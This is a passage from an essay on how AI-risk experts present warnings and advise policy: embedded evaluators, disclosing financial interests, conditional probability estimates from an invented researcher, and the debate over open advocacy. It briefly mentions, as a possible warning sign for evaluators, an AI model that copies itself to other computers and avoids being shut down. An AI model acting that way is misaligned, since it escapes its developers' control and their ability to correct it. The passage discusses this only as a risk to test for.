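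Amodei cites banking as a precedent, since government supervisors sometimes work inside large banks, but their record is mixed. After the 2008 financial crisis, David Beim of Columbia University studied supervision for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and found that its staff had often deferred to the banks they watched. Supervisors of Silicon Valley Bank noticed many of its problems but did not make it fix them, and 31 of their warnings were unresolved when it collapsed in 2023. Those supervisors also had legal powers that METR lacks. The case for embedded evaluators in AI therefore rests mostly on argument, supported by a few months of practice at one company.

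### Disclosing financial interests

Experts could also disclose what they stand to gain. This would keep opponents from presenting those interests as a dramatic revelation and let readers judge for themselves, but experiments give reasons to be cautious about disclosure.

In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to guess the value of coins in a jar, with suggestions from advisers who had seen the jar up close. Some advisers earned more when the guess was too high. They exaggerated more when they had to disclose this, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning. The guessers discounted the advice, but by too little, and their guesses were less accurate than when they weren't told about the incentive.

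An AI scientist who cares about their reputation may behave better than an anonymous adviser in a laboratory experiment. Disclosing interests could also damage a sound warning, as the experiments by Barnes and colleagues suggest. The case for disclosure rests on fairness to the audience. The evidence that it improves judgements is weak, so it works best alongside claims that people can check.

### A vague warning rewritten

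Dr Ames, the invented researcher, might write: "AI could soon slip out of our control, and we must act before it is too late." Almost anyone could use this sentence. A more careful version, also with invented numbers, might read:

> Suppose companies keep improving AI as fast as they did in 2026. If no law requires outside testing, I see a 10% chance that an AI system its developer cannot shut down will cause at least 10,000 deaths by the end of 2036. If compulsory testing begins in 2028, I put the chance at 6%. I would raise both figures if, before 2029, an outside evaluator found that a model could copy itself onto other computers and survive there for a month. I do not know whether China would accept compulsory testing. I advise a testing firm that would profit from it.

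The estimates of 10% and 6% are conditional probabilities, meaning chances that apply only if a stated assumption holds. They separate Ames's opinion of the technology from her opinion of politicians. If *L* is the chance that the testing law passes, her overall estimate, in per cent, is

10(1 − *L*) + 6*L* = 10 − 4*L*.

If an expert puts the risk from AI at 10% without a proposed law and 6% with it, and thinks the law has an even chance of passing, her overall estimate is 8%. A colleague who agrees with her about AI but gives the law a 90% chance would say 6.4%. Newspapers would report that the experts disagreed about AI, although they disagreed only about whether the law would pass.

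Ames's numbers also limit what others can claim she supports. She thinks testing would reduce the risk by four percentage points. A minister who wants the state to own the AI companies can't use that figure to support the policy and needs a separate estimate. Someone making the race argument can't cite her as an authority on China. But a newspaper could still print "Scientist sees 10% chance of AI disaster", which would leave out the assumption and the remedy.

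In a 2014 study of 24 countries, the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues found that people understood the IPCC's probability phrases better when the number appeared beside the words. The IPCC uses "very likely" to mean a probability of at least 90%, but people usually took such phrases to mean something much closer to even odds than the IPCC intended. Anthropic's claims that various dangers are "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" probably invite similar misreadings.

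The time limit makes the forecast easier to check, but if no disaster happens by 2036, Ames was not necessarily wrong, because she gave that outcome a 90% chance. Her earlier sign, a model that copies itself, can be tested sooner but may not settle much. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute brought together people who put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at around 20% and sceptics who put it at around 0.1%. They looked for events before 2030 that would change both groups' minds. One of the best they found was a report from an evaluator such as METR that AI could replicate itself and avoid being shut down, but even that would have closed only a small part of the gap.

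### The case for open advocacy

Some researchers think such caution is a mistake when the danger is so large. They argue that if AI could kill everyone within a decade, experts who know of a promising policy should recommend it rather than list options, because keeping quiet may waste time that nobody can recover.

They also argue that a panel that stays neutral and recommends nothing helps AI companies, because development continues unless governments act. The companies have lobbyists and political funds, so if independent scientists only describe options, most of the specific recommendations legislators hear will come from people with money at stake. Three climate researchers, Bruce Glavovic, Timothy Smith and Iain White, took this argument further in *The tragedy of climate change science* (2021). Emissions had kept rising despite repeated IPCC reports, so they proposed that scientists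 stop producing such assessments until governments acted on the ones they had.

Their complaint about governments is fair, but it doesn't show that advocacy would have done better, since scientists also advocated openly throughout those decades. There isn't much evidence from AI that advocacy works better, either. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton campaigned for California's first AI safety bill and lost, and the state adopted a weaker one after a report from a group that endorsed no bill. But John Kotcher's experiment suggests that advocacy damages scientists' credibility less than many of them fear.

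An expert can assess evidence in one role and advocate policy in another. Bengio chairs a report that recommends no policy, and under his own name he has called for a prohibition on superintelligence. A government that rejects the prohibition can still use the report if it trusts him to keep the two roles separate. His opponents can cite his advocacy to discredit the report, which would be harder to do if the chair had no public position. But nearly everyone who knows enough to chair such a report has an opinion about what governments should do, and a chair who kept that opinion private would be harder to check for bias.
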